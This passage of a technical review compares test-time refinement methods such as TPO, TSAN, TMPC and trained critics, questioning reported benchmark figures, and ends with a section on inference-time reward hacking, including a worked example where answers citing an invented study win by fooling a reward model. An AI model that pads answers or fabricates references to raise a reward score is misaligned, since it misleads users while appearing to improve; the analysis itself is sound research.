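One of their worked examples shows how merging can go wrong. The user asks for a dialogue about love in the spirit of the philosopher Jiddu Krishnamurti, and the four initial answers are similar greetings. The analysis lists emotional intelligence, openness and curiosity as strengths of all four, which does little to help compare them. The merged answer then repeats this list as if it were part of the reply. One of the four revised answers still opens with a sentence about the attention mechanism, which would mean nothing to the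 user.

### TPO on a compressed 70B model

Mo and colleagues ran TPO on a quantised version of the SFT model that Li and colleagues used. Quantising saves memory by storing each weight in about four bits instead of the usual 16. Mo's group sampled four answers at a time and used the FsfairX reward model. The table gives the scores after three rounds, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, also quantised, for comparison. Both language models date from 2024.

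| Measure | SFT | SFT + TPO | SFT + TSAN | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 3.0 | 18.0 | 18.6 | 21.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | 4.9 | 20.2 | 17.1 | 18.2 |
| Arena-Hard 2 (%) | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| HH-RLHF (reward) | −6.65 | −2.96 | −2.88 | −2.45 |
| BeaverTails (reward) | −10.07 | −6.67 | −6.63 | −7.50 |
| XSTest (%) | 75.2 | 76.6 | 78.8 | 69.2 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 22.0 | 32.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |

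TPO raised every score. The gain in mathematics, from 110 correct answers to 160, is well beyond chance. The gain on Arena-Hard 2 is about four queries out of 750 and could easily be luck. (Arena-Hard 2 is a newer version of the test with a stronger opponent, o3-mini, so its scores can't be compared with those on the original.)

In Mo and colleagues' results, Instruct scores higher than TSAN on both AlpacaEval 2 win rates and on HH-RLHF, although their abstract claims that TSAN outperforms Instruct after three rounds. The abstract also claims that TSAN surpasses the best earlier test-time method. TSAN scores higher than TPO on five of the seven measures, but lower on the raw win rate and in mathematics. If the runs are treated as independent samples, none of the differences in percentage scores between TSAN and TPO exceeds two standard errors. For this model, merging answers, as TSAN does,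 worked about as well as revising one, as TPO does.

Length seems to matter much less here than in the original tests. The raw win rate rose by 15.3 points and the length-controlled rate by 14.9, so almost all of the gain remains after controlling for length, compared with only about a fifth in Li and colleagues' results.

The SFT model's strange starting point makes this result weaker evidence for TPO. Before TPO, the length correction lowered the model's win rate from 4.9% to 3.0%, which implies that its answers were usually longer than the baseline's. In Li and colleagues' test, the correction raised the same model's win rate, which implies shorter answers. Long answers that lose 95% of the time may well have been rambling or repetitive. If so, much of TPO's 15-point gain would have come from replacing broken text, which is easier than improving a sound answer.

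### Baselines that don't match

The starting scores in the two studies differ far more than they should. These are the results without TPO or TSAN:

| Model and measure | Li and colleagues | Mo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 27.8 | 3.0 |
| SFT, MATH-500 (%) | 61.8 | 22.0 |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 36.9 | 21.7 |
| Instruct, MATH-500 (%) | 66.4 | 24.0 |
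| Mistral-Small, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 45.7 | 15.8 |
| Mistral-Small, MATH-500 (%) | 57.6 | 27.6 |

Quantisation can make a model less accurate, but it can't be the whole explanation. Mo and colleagues mark the two Llama models as quantised but not Mistral-Small, which still solved fewer than half as many mathematics problems as in the original study.

The marking of the mathematics test probably isn't at fault either, because two newer models scored 90% and 96% on it in the same study. More likely, something went wrong in how the older models were run. A badly formatted prompt or a limit that cuts answers off early could lower scores on every test. Either fault would also make TPO look more effective than it is, since a loop that samples 16 answers over three rounds can discard the damaged ones.

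The scores after five rounds are also odd. TPO's average reward on HH-RLHF was −2.96 after both three and five rounds, and its scores on Arena-Hard 2, XSTest and MATH-500 didn't change either. Li and colleagues found that the SFT model's new answers kept improving over five rounds. With 500 prompts and finely graded scores, one would expect two more rounds to improve at least some answers and change the average.

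### A reward score that shouldn't fall

Mo and colleagues also ran TPO and TSAN for five rounds on gpt-oss 20B, a reasoning model with public weights that OpenAI released in 2025. It is a newer and much stronger starting point.

| Measure | gpt-oss 20B | With TPO | With TSAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 61.6 | 63.9 | 67.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | 70.3 | 72.7 | 75.9 |
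| Arena-Hard 2 (%) | 72.5 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| HH-RLHF (reward) | 1.63 | 1.44 | 1.68 |
| BeaverTails (reward) | −7.45 | −6.20 | −5.98 |
| XSTest (%) | 84.5 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 96.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |

TPO raised win rates by two to three points and lowered the mathematics score by five problems out of 500, but none of these changes is clearly different from chance. TSAN beat TPO by 7.6 points on Arena-Hard 2, a lead of more than three standard errors, and brought the model close to the 84.4% scored by gpt-oss 120B, a version six times the size. Merging may therefore help more when the model is strong enough to write several answers worth merging.

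The fall in reward on HH-RLHF, from 1.63 to 1.44, is hard to explain. TPO's final answer can't score below the best of its first four answers, which should on average beat a single answer. Mo and colleagues used FsfairX both to guide the loop and to score the results, so the fall can't come from two reward models disagreeing. Chance is also an unlikely explanation over 500 prompts.

TSAN has the same guarantee and the same problem. With Qwen-3-Plus, a model available only through an API, the reward on HH-RLHF fell from 2.47 to 1.96.

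Mo and colleagues may have reported the average of each round's new answers and then kept the best round so far. This could explain both the fall below the starting score and the scores that stayed fixed after three rounds, since a later round that did worse wouldn't change the reported score. They may instead have scored different text in the two cases, for example by leaving the model's reasoning in one set of answers and removing it from the other. Either way, the HH-RLHF figures shouldn't count as evidence that TPO makes gpt-oss worse.

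The Qwen run fills a gap left by the original experiments, which used only models with public weights. TSAN makes the same kinds of text request as TPO, and it raised Qwen-3-Plus from 47.3% to 72.1% on Arena-Hard 2 without access to the model's internals. But on AlpacaEval 2 the length-controlled win rate fell from 65.1% to 57.6% while the raw rate rose slightly, so one effect of TSAN was to make the answers longer.

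### Rewriting in smaller pieces

Wang and colleagues raise a different objection to TPO, that there are too many possible whole answers to search well (the curse of dimensionality). They treat writing as a series of decisions and ask how large each decision should be. Methods such as ARGS decide one token at a time, which makes it hard to tell which of several hundred tokens made the finished answer good or bad. Wang and colleagues call this the curse of horizon.

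A made-up example shows why the size of the step matters. Suppose a translation has ten sentences and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. One attempt gets all ten right with probability $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$, and the best of three attempts is perfect only about 29% of the time. If the program could keep the correct sentences from each attempt, every sentence would need to be right just once in three tries, and the chance of a perfect translation would be

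$$\big(1 - 0.2^3\big)^{10} \approx 0.92.$$

The example assumes that a scorer can judge each sentence separately and that the pieces fit together. It also treats every attempt as a fresh start, which understates what TPO can do, because its policy model is given the chosen response and can copy the good parts. The argument is strongest for long answers that the model rewrites from scratch.

Wang and colleagues' own method, Textual Model Predictive Control (TMPC), borrows from engineering. A controller for a vehicle, say, plans several seconds ahead, carries out only part of the plan and then plans again. TMPC writes complete answers, cuts them into segments and stores the good segments in a buffer. If $\tau^{(1)}, \dots, \tau^{(K)}$ are the $K$ answers from one round and $R(s,a)$ is the score of segment $a$ for prompt $s$, the segments that qualify are

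$$\big\{\,a \in \tau^{(1)}, \dots, \tau^{(K)} \;:\; R(s,a) \ge \alpha\,\big\},$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold. When the buffer is full, a better segment replaces a worse one. In the next round, the model receives segments from the buffer and writes new complete answers based on them. TMPC writes no critiques. For variety, it asks for one concise answer, one detailed answer and one balanced answer.

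The buffer guides the model, but the model doesn't always follow it. In one translation from a Chinese novel, the first and third sentences scored above the threshold and the second didn't. The next version corrected the second sentence, which had missed that the hero was confident of getting away safely. But it also completely reworded the third, which the buffer was supposed to preserve.

### Translation, code and conversation

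Wang and colleagues tested TPO and TMPC on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small 2024 model whose reward scores fell in Li and colleagues' experiments. They ran TPO with three answers at a time instead of five, and with reward models they had trained themselves.

The first task was to translate passages of Chinese fiction, with four rounds of TPO. The scores come from an automatic measure of translation quality that was not used in those rounds.

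| Into | No loop | Best-of-60 | TPO | TMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.4 | 91.0 | 88.8 | 94.6 |
| Russian | 86.3 | 84.9 | 92.6 | 91.5 |
| German | 89.0 | 82.7 | 87.7 | 91.7 |

TPO improved translation into English and Russian but slightly worsened it into German. A second measure, the share of sentences with no counterpart in the other language, may help explain why. Such mismatches usually occur because the model left something out or added something. TPO cut this share from 10.5% to 5.6% for translation into English and from 4.2% to 0.7% for Russian, but raised it from 4.4% to 6.8% for German.

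Picking the highest-scoring of 60 translations gave a worse result than taking a single one when translating into Russian and German. The reward model apparently gave higher scores to poor translations in those languages, although it had matched 88.5% of the preferences in its validation data. TPO still gained 6.3 points into Russian with the same reward model. Since selecting by this score seems to do harm, the gain probably came from the rewriting. This is some of the better evidence that TPO does more than sample and select, though Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the gain came from the critiques or simply from a second attempt.

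The second task was MBPP, a set of 500 short Python problems. TPO solved 48% of them after four rounds, and more rounds helped only slightly. TMPC solved 61%, and the gap between the two is about four standard errors.

The reward in this task was the share of a problem's tests that a program passed. The final score also depends on those tests, so both loops had access to the scoring criteria while they searched. But TMPC gave the model the number of tests its best program had passed, whereas TPO's critique prompt doesn't include scores. Scores are also often tied, because each problem has around three tests. If every program fails every test, TPO labels one "chosen" and another "rejected" at random, and the policy model then explains a difference that doesn't exist.

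Passing some tests isn't always a sign of progress. For a problem that asks whether a number is the difference of two squares, TMPC stored a program that checks whether the number is itself a square. The program passed one of three tests, which is easy to do by luck when the answer is always true or false.

Wang and colleagues compared TMPC and TPO on conversation at equal numbers of calls to the model. TMPC used ten calls, one for a first answer and nine for three rounds of three. By their count, TPO also used ten, in two rounds that each produced three answers, a critique and a set of revision instructions. With ten calls each, TMPC's average reward matched or exceeded TPO's, and TPO needed about 20 calls to catch up.

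Their count seems to leave out TPO's first batch of three answers. Including it, two rounds take 13 calls, which makes TPO look slightly less efficient still. In terms of time, though, TPO came out ahead. Two rounds took 90 seconds per answer and TMPC took 108, compared with eight seconds for the model alone. (Wang and colleagues had removed the software that speeds up TPO's generation, so a real service would be faster.)

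The comparison also relies on the score that both loops were designed to raise. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare TMPC's answers with those from DPO and best-of-20 sampling, but not with TPO's. For conversation, they therefore showed that TMPC reaches a given reward with fewer calls, but not that people or an outside judge prefer its answers to TPO's.

### What if the feedback knows more?

Other methods keep the loop and change where the feedback comes from. In *Feedback Descent*, Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) developed a close relative of TPO, but compared it with TextGrad, not TPO. The program keeps the best version of a text so far. An evaluator compares each new version with it, picks the better one and explains why in writing. The next attempt draws on all the feedback so far, including comments on versions that lost, whereas TPO discards its critiques after each round.

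Lee and colleagues' most revealing test was to design molecules that might work as drugs. A molecule can be written as a line of text, and a docking program estimates how tightly it binds to a protein. The score combined this estimate with a measure of how much the molecule resembles known drugs. They then removed or scrambled parts of the evaluator's feedback, which contained chemical properties, docking details and comparisons with known compounds.

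| Version | Average score, six proteins |
|---|---|
| Full feedback | 9.91 |
| Only which molecule was better | 8.17 |
| No feedback, best-of-N | 8.13 |
| Feedback taken from other pairs | 7.81 |
| TextGrad | 7.89 |

For scale, the top 0.1% of a database of 260,000 molecules begins at 9.24. Irrelevant feedback did worse than none, so the content mattered. Kim and colleagues found a smaller effect in a similar test on writing tasks.

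In the second row, the model was told only which molecule was better, and it did no better than random sampling. This is less encouraging for TPO, because its reward model also provides only a ranking. But it is much harder to guess which molecule a docking program will rate better than which answer a reader will prefer, so TPO should do better than this on everyday questions.

Lee and colleagues also credit the stored feedback for their method's lead over TextGrad, which revises only the latest version. That may well be right over 1,000 steps, but TPO's two rounds produce little feedback to store. Jiang and colleagues found that including earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt made a small model more likely to repeat itself.

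The exact numbers call for some caution because results evidently vary a good deal from run to run. When Lee and colleagues scrambled part of the feedback for three of the proteins, scrambling 25% did more harm than scrambling 50% in two cases. The gap between full feedback and none is still too large for this variation to explain.

### Training a separate critic and editor

In TPO, one model writes, criticises and revises answers. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used separate models for criticism and revision. (This first author is not the Wang behind TMPC.) More than 7,000 people commented on models' answers, and other people edited answers to follow the comments. NVIDIA trained a feedback model on the comments and an edit model on the edits, both starting from Llama 3.3 70B.

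They tested the pair on answers from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, a preference-trained model from 2024, and ran several variations to see which parts helped. The lengths in the table are from a third test, MT Bench.

| Set-up | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |
| Model criticises and edits its own answer | 64.6 | 84.6 | 3,587 |
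| Trained feedback and edit models | 62.8 | 87.0 | 2,614 |
| The same, without reinforcement learning | 64.4 | 86.4 | 2,284 |
| Edit model trained without feedback | 67.4 | 84.5 | 2,534 |

The method in the second row is the most similar to TPO, although it has no reward model and no rejected response. Self-criticism helped with AlpacaEval 2's easier questions but not with Arena-Hard's difficult ones, and it made answers 63% longer. The model's comments on its own work were four to five times as long as the trained model's and often included requests for more detail, much like TPO's revision instructions in the desert example.

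On the easier questions, an editor that received no feedback scored best. Feedback seemed to help on the hard ones, where the comparable editor scored 86.4% with it and 84.5% without. That difference is only slightly larger than the margin of error on each score, about 1.5 points. If the pattern is real, it may explain why studies disagree about the value of criticism. A capable model may be able to improve answers to easy questions without feedback, but require feedback that identifies what is wrong with answers to hard ones.

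NVIDIA also compared revision with selection, using about the same amount of generated text for each. Best-of-16 sampling scored 88.5% on Arena-Hard. Revising eight first answers, each with 16 useful comments, scored 91.0% when the same reward model chose the winner. The paper's headline figure of 92.7% comes from switching to a newer selection model. NVIDIA didn't try that model on best-of-16, so the fair estimate of what feedback and editing add is 2.5 points.

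*HelpSteer3* includes a human evaluation, unlike the TSAN and TMPC studies. Annotators compared the full system's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts, of which 44 gave usable results. They preferred the revised answer 16 times and the original seven times, and rated the other 21 pairs about the same. If revision made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

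## Which models and tasks can it improve?

TPO didn't work for every model that Li and colleagues tried. When they ran it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small preference-trained model from 2024, with the HH-RLHF prompts, the average reward of the new answers fell from round to round. In each round the model rewrote its best answer so far, and on average the rewrite was worse.

Li and colleagues conclude that a policy model must follow instructions well enough to interpret criticism and act on it. They add that none of their models were specially trained to critique and revise answers in this way, and that small models might be able to do so after fine-tuning.

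This is plausible, but the experiment covers only one small model and one dataset. The next larger model they tested has 22 billion weights, so any threshold could lie well above 8 billion, or depend on something other than size. Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model of the same size, improved its writing with every kind of feedback that Kim and colleagues gave it. The experiment also doesn't show whether the 8B model wrote poor critiques or followed good ones badly. Having the 8B and 70B models critique each other's answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

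The loop returns the best answer from any round, so a user wouldn't have seen the scores fall, but they would have waited for rounds that added little.

Wang and colleagues did get gains from TPO with the same 8B model when translating fiction into English and Russian. The task may explain the difference, because a model can check a translation against the original text and add a missing sentence, while an open conversation has no reference to check against. The two groups also measured different things. Li and colleagues averaged over all the new drafts, while a user of Wang and colleagues' system would get only the selected one. Selection can't be the whole explanation, though, because selecting one of 60 Russian translations as the best lowered quality.

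### Judging, explaining and rewriting

The reward model judges which answers are better but passes on only a ranking, so the loop depends on the policy model to explain why one answer is better than another and to write an improved version.

*RefineBench* gives some idea of where models fall short. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. The table gives pass rates for two Llama models from 2024. Every row after the first is for the fifth attempt.

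| Help given | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (%) | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| No help | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Full checklist | not tested | 48.2 |
| Feedback on each unmet item | 30.1 | 69.7 |

The 70B model could often fix its answers when it was given the requirements for a good one. TPO's reward model doesn't supply those requirements, so the policy model has to infer them from two examples. When models received feedback on only half of the checklist, they fixed those items but still did poorly on the rest.

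The 8B model passed only 30.1% of the problems even with direct feedback, so finding faults isn't its only difficulty. This partly supports Li and colleagues' explanation. But the problems include bar exam essays and graduate-level mathematics, and following advice on an everyday question should be easier.

Critiques from small models can also lead to worse revisions than no critique at all. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had five Llama models from 2023 and 2024 revise their answers, and GPT-4 compared each revision with the original. With ties counted as half a win, revisions written without a critique won 72.6% of the comparisons. Revisions guided by models with 7 to 13 billion weights that had not been trained to critique won between 63.6% and 75.8%, and three of these five critics led to worse results than no critique.

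The evidence is mixed. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that a separate self-criticism step improved revision on reasoning problems in most settings, especially for weaker models. The models tested included Llama-3.1-8B, so this model can use its own criticism under some conditions.

### Where quality is a matter of degree

TPO should be most useful on tasks where answers can be better or worse by degrees. For example, revision may improve advice on learning the guitar by adding a practice schedule, putting the steps in a clearer order or warning about a common mistake. A weak addition does limited harm because the rest of the advice is still usable, whereas one wrong change to a calculation can make the result wrong.

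Yu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When their models revised without a critique, GPT-4 preferred the revision 75% of the time in dialogue, 78% in summarising and 80% in question answering, compared with 65% in mathematics and 66% in programming. These preferences may partly reflect the length of the answers, since Yu and colleagues don't report correcting for it.

Added detail also doesn't suit some open tasks. A summary has to leave things out, and a user who asks for one sentence doesn't want five. If the reward model scores fuller answers higher regardless of the request, the critiques will probably lead the model to add detail even on these tasks.

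### Where an answer is right or wrong

Early tests of self-correction on reasoning problems were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from 75.8% to 41.8% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B also lost accuracy.

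When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers to decide when to end each revision loop, GPT-3.5 scored 84.3% and 89.7% on two benchmarks. The model could often produce the right answer but could not identify when to stop revising it. The multiple-choice result overstates its ability, because repeated guessing will eventually find the right option if it stops only when the answer is correct.

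They also found that a poor first prompt can make revision look useful. On a constrained writing task, Self-Refine's original prompts raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. With clearer instructions, the first answer scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. TPO users could check whether asking for examples or more detail in the first prompt makes revision unnecessary.

Later results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models with public weights, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on reading comprehension, GSM8K and causal inference. One revision without new information lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Whether revision helps depends on how often it repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones:

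$$\Delta = (1-A)\,R - A\,H$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $R$ is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and $H$ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Revision therefore raises accuracy only when $A$ is below $R/(R+H)$. The table applies this threshold to some of Zhang's counts.

| Model and test | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy | Change (points) |
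|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, reading | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91% | −0.3 |

The two Llama models corrected wrong answers at the same rate, and the larger one was far less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. The larger model still lost accuracy because it had few wrong answers to correct. A model that is right more often at first needs more reliable revisions to improve its accuracy.

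Llama-3.1-8B's very low starting score probably inflates its gain. Some of Zhang's runs asked for the final answer directly or limited the answer to 256 tokens. If this run did either, the model may not have been able to work through the problem on its first attempt.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that self-correction works best when a model can check its answer. They tested newer models, mostly from the second half of 2025. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions, where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Self-correction raised Mistral Large's accuracy on these problems from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. None of the five models changed a right answer to a wrong one in more than 2.1% of cases.

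On expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 11.0% correctly at first and 13.5% after revision, but it kept fewer than a quarter of its original correct answers. This looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a 2025 benchmark, reports sizeable gains from self-correction, which were steadier when models could consult outside sources.

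Most of these comparisons give revision extra computation, and simpler uses of that computation can work better. When Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to GSM8K problems, accuracy was 83.0% with nine responses, compared with 88.2% for majority voting, which takes the most common of nine independent answers. TPO samples 15 answers at its standard setting, so majority voting is a natural comparison for its gains on MATH-500, but Li and colleagues don't report that comparison.

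### Why a test or proof checker is a better guide

Unlike these self-correction methods, TPO uses a reward model's scores to choose which answers to keep. A revision that makes a right answer wrong does no harm if the reward model still scores the original higher. This protection depends on how reliably the reward model scores right answers above wrong ones.

Suppose it prefers the right answer in a fraction $a$ of the cases where one version is right and the other wrong. The user then gets a share $aR$ of the wrong answers repaired and $(1-a)H$ of the right answers spoiled, so the break-even accuracy becomes

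$$\frac{aR}{aR+(1-a)H}.$$

With Llama-3.1-8B's repair and spoiling rates on GSM8K, a scorer that chooses at random leaves the break-even point, the initial accuracy above which revision does more harm than good, at 65%. A scorer that is right 70% of the time raises it to 81%, and one that is right 90% of the time raises it to 94%. With a perfect scorer, revision can't lower accuracy.

A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, so it favours correct answers only indirectly. People may choose a clear, confident explanation that contains an error over a clumsy one that is correct. A unit test runs a program and compares its output with the expected result, so the program's style makes no difference. Unit tests can miss errors too, but a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong.

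A test or proof checker can also show when to stop and what to fix. A reward score of −0.3 doesn't show whether an answer is correct or which line is wrong. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a system that revises mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, until they pass. The system in *Magenta* (2026) uses Lean's feedback to decide whether the mathematics or its translation into Lean is wrong, and revises only that part. A proof can still pass without solving the original problem if the formal statement doesn't match it.

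A model trained to judge correctness falls between a preference score and a formal checker. The verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) looks for faults in proofs written in ordinary language. To label new proofs for training, the system runs several independent analyses and checks whether the faults they report are real. It marks a proof as correct only if it confirms no faults. This takes more computation than scoring an answer once, but it produces specific objections that a model can act on.

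Judging finished answers can't supply facts that the policy model lacks. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, says that self-criticism can't identify information the model doesn't have, and that it works less well when the critic and the writer share blind spots. TPO uses the same model for both. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) took small reasoning models that had started to go wrong and compared the effect of prompting them to reflect further with that of giving them relevant outside information. Among the problems that remained unsolved, gaps in knowledge were much more common in science than in mathematics. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, looking something up is likely to help more than another round of rewriting.

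### Training a model to criticise

If a model writes poor critiques, developers can train it to write better ones. Yu and colleagues' method, refinement-oriented critique optimisation (RCO), rewards a critique for leading to a better answer rather than for sounding convincing.

For each original answer $y_0$ to a prompt $x$, the critic writes four critiques. The model that wrote the answer then produces five revisions from each critique. A judge model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, compares every revision with the original twice, swapping their order to reduce bias. The reward for critique $c_i$, called its critique utility, is the average result:

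$$\mathrm{CU}(c_i \mid y_0,x) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{PS}(y_{ij},y_0), \qquad M=5.$$

PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision $y_{ij}$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. Training then makes useful critiques more probable, with a penalty for diverging from the original critic. This is mathematically close to DPO, but Yu and colleagues estimate the normalising term $Z$ from the four critiques instead of cancelling it.

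Training used 8,000 answers from four Llama models. With four critiques per answer and five revisions per critique, each critic requires 160,000 revisions and 320,000 comparisons.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred revised answers to the originals, counting ties as half, and the accuracy of the revised answers on GSM8K. The test used prompts from datasets outside the training set. Accuracy on GSM8K before revision was 42.1%.

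| Source of the critique | Revision preferred (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 54.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, untrained | 70.8 | 48.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, RCO | 81.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 75.8 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on preferred critiques | 72.9 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, RCO | 84.3 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, untrained | 82.2 | 76.1 |

RCO made the 8B critic slightly better than the untrained 70B one, as judged by GPT-4, though not on GSM8K. A strong critic may help partly by supplying solutions that the reviser couldn't find. That is less likely to explain the gains from the Llama-2-7B critic, which was no larger than any of the models whose answers it critiqued but, once trained, still raised their accuracy by 22 points.

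Training on critiques that a judge preferred was much less effective. In a human evaluation of 200 answers, people preferred RCO's critique in 38% of cases and the preference-trained critic's in 29.5%. The gap was wider for the resulting revisions, at 47.5% to 27%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the preference-trained critic often analysed faults thoroughly but gave vague suggestions, which may explain why the training was less effective. A good explanation of why one answer is better, which TPO prompts the model to give, may therefore be a poor guide to revision.

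Other methods also train the model that writes the answers. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several that teach a model to correct itself through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

Training a critic loses TPO's advantage of needing no training. RCO doesn't change the policy model's weights, so a developer could still pair a trained critic with a model available only through a text interface. But the critic's weights may contain the judge's preferences, and a user with different preferences might need a new critic. This may matter less than it seems, because five of the six judges Yu and colleagues tried, including the critic itself, led to similar results. RCO may mostly teach critics to give specific, workable advice, which would be useful whatever the user prefers.

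### Models that already check their work

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and they often check and correct themselves as they do. An outer loop such as TPO repeats some of that checking and correction.

There appears to be no published test of TPO on a reasoning model released in 2026. The closest is Mo and colleagues' test on gpt-oss 20B, a 2025 model, whose win rates and mathematics scores changed too little to distinguish from chance. The strongest model Stav and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, gained only 1.4 and 1.1 points on two sets of difficult reasoning problems, and only the first gain was statistically significant. They suggest that the model had little room to improve or had already corrected itself while reasoning.

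In *RefineBench*, even reasoning models with plenty of room to improve gained little by themselves. Over five attempts, GPT-5's pass rate rose from 27.5% to 29.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 29.5% to 31.3%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 8.1% to 7.9%. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69.7% less reasoning after its first attempt. In one example from the study, it mostly confirmed that its earlier answer was consistent instead of trying another approach. Some gains were larger, such as Claude Opus 4.1's 7.8 points on law problems.

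The same models improved when they received feedback on the items they had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 8.1% to 91.4%. An outer loop can therefore still help a reasoning model if it brings in information the model doesn't have.

On mathematics problems, TPO's ranking may add little to the checking a reasoning model already does. TPO could be more useful for matters of taste, because checking an answer doesn't reveal whether a particular user would prefer it brief or detailed. A fair test would compare longer reasoning, best-of-N sampling and TPO on a 2026 reasoning model, using the same amount of computation for each. It should also use reward models with different preferences, to see whether TPO can steer the model towards answers it wouldn't otherwise have given.

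## Does a higher reward score mean a better answer?

A higher reward score usually means a better answer, but the score becomes less reliable as a program searches harder for high scores. TPO returns the highest-scoring answer it has found, out of 15 at the standard setting or 120 at the large one. That answer may be the best of them, or just the one that the reward model overrated most. If overrated answers are chosen often enough, further searching makes the final answers worse while their scores keep rising.

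Reward hacking can happen without any change to a model's weights. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judgement and optimised against a second, imperfect one. Past a certain point, more optimisation lowered the gold-standard score, both with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, and with best-of-N sampling, which doesn't.

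### How a rare error can decide the winner

Suppose 49 out of 50 answers to a medical question are sound, and the reward model gives each of these a score equal to its true quality, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining 1 in 50 cite a study that doesn't exist. Their true quality is −2, but the reward model overrates citations and scores them 4.

Sound answers almost never score as high as 4, so best-of-N returns an answer with an invented study whenever the sample contains one. If $m_N$ is the average quality of the best of $N$ sound answers, the average true quality of the returned answer is

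$$0.98^N\, m_N - 2\,(1 - 0.98^N).$$

| Answers sampled | Chance that the winner cites an invented study | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 10% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 26% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 70% | 3.5 | −0.7 |
| 120 | 91% | 3.9 | −1.6 |

The true quality of the highest-scoring answer peaks when it is chosen from eight answers. When it is chosen from 60, it is on average worse than a single answer picked at random, although its score is much higher. A developer who checked this reward model on a random sample of answers would find it right 98% of the time.

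Errors don't always do this much damage. Suppose instead that each score is the true quality plus a random error, and that both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 60 answers then scores 3.28 on average, half of it quality and half error. The score overstates the improvement by a factor of two, but sampling more answers still raises quality. Quality falls only if the worst errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers.

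Something like this probably happened in Wang and colleagues' translation tests, where the highest-scoring of 60 translations into Russian or German was worse than a single translation generated without any selection.

TPO could make such errors more common than plain sampling does. In the desert example, the revision instructions asked for studies and references, and a policy model that can't look anything up may invent them. If the share of rewrites citing an invented study rose from 2% to 20%, a set of ten would include at least one such rewrite 89% of the time. That rewrite would also become the chosen response for the next round, and the critique might well praise its citations.

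### When does more searching start to hurt?

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a formal account. They consider methods with one adjustable setting $\theta$, such as $N$ in best-of-N. Raising $\theta$ increases the average reward score and moves the answers further from those the model would normally give. Reward hacking occurs if there is a setting $\theta^\dagger$ beyond which the true reward $r_t$ is always lower:

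$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta^\dagger}[r_t] > \mathbb{E}_{\theta}[r_t] \quad \text{for all } \theta > \theta^\dagger.$$

They use the term "hacking threshold" for the setting at which the true reward peaks, which is eight answers in the medical example. Under this definition, reward hacking requires true quality to fall, so a score that only overstates an improvement doesn't count.

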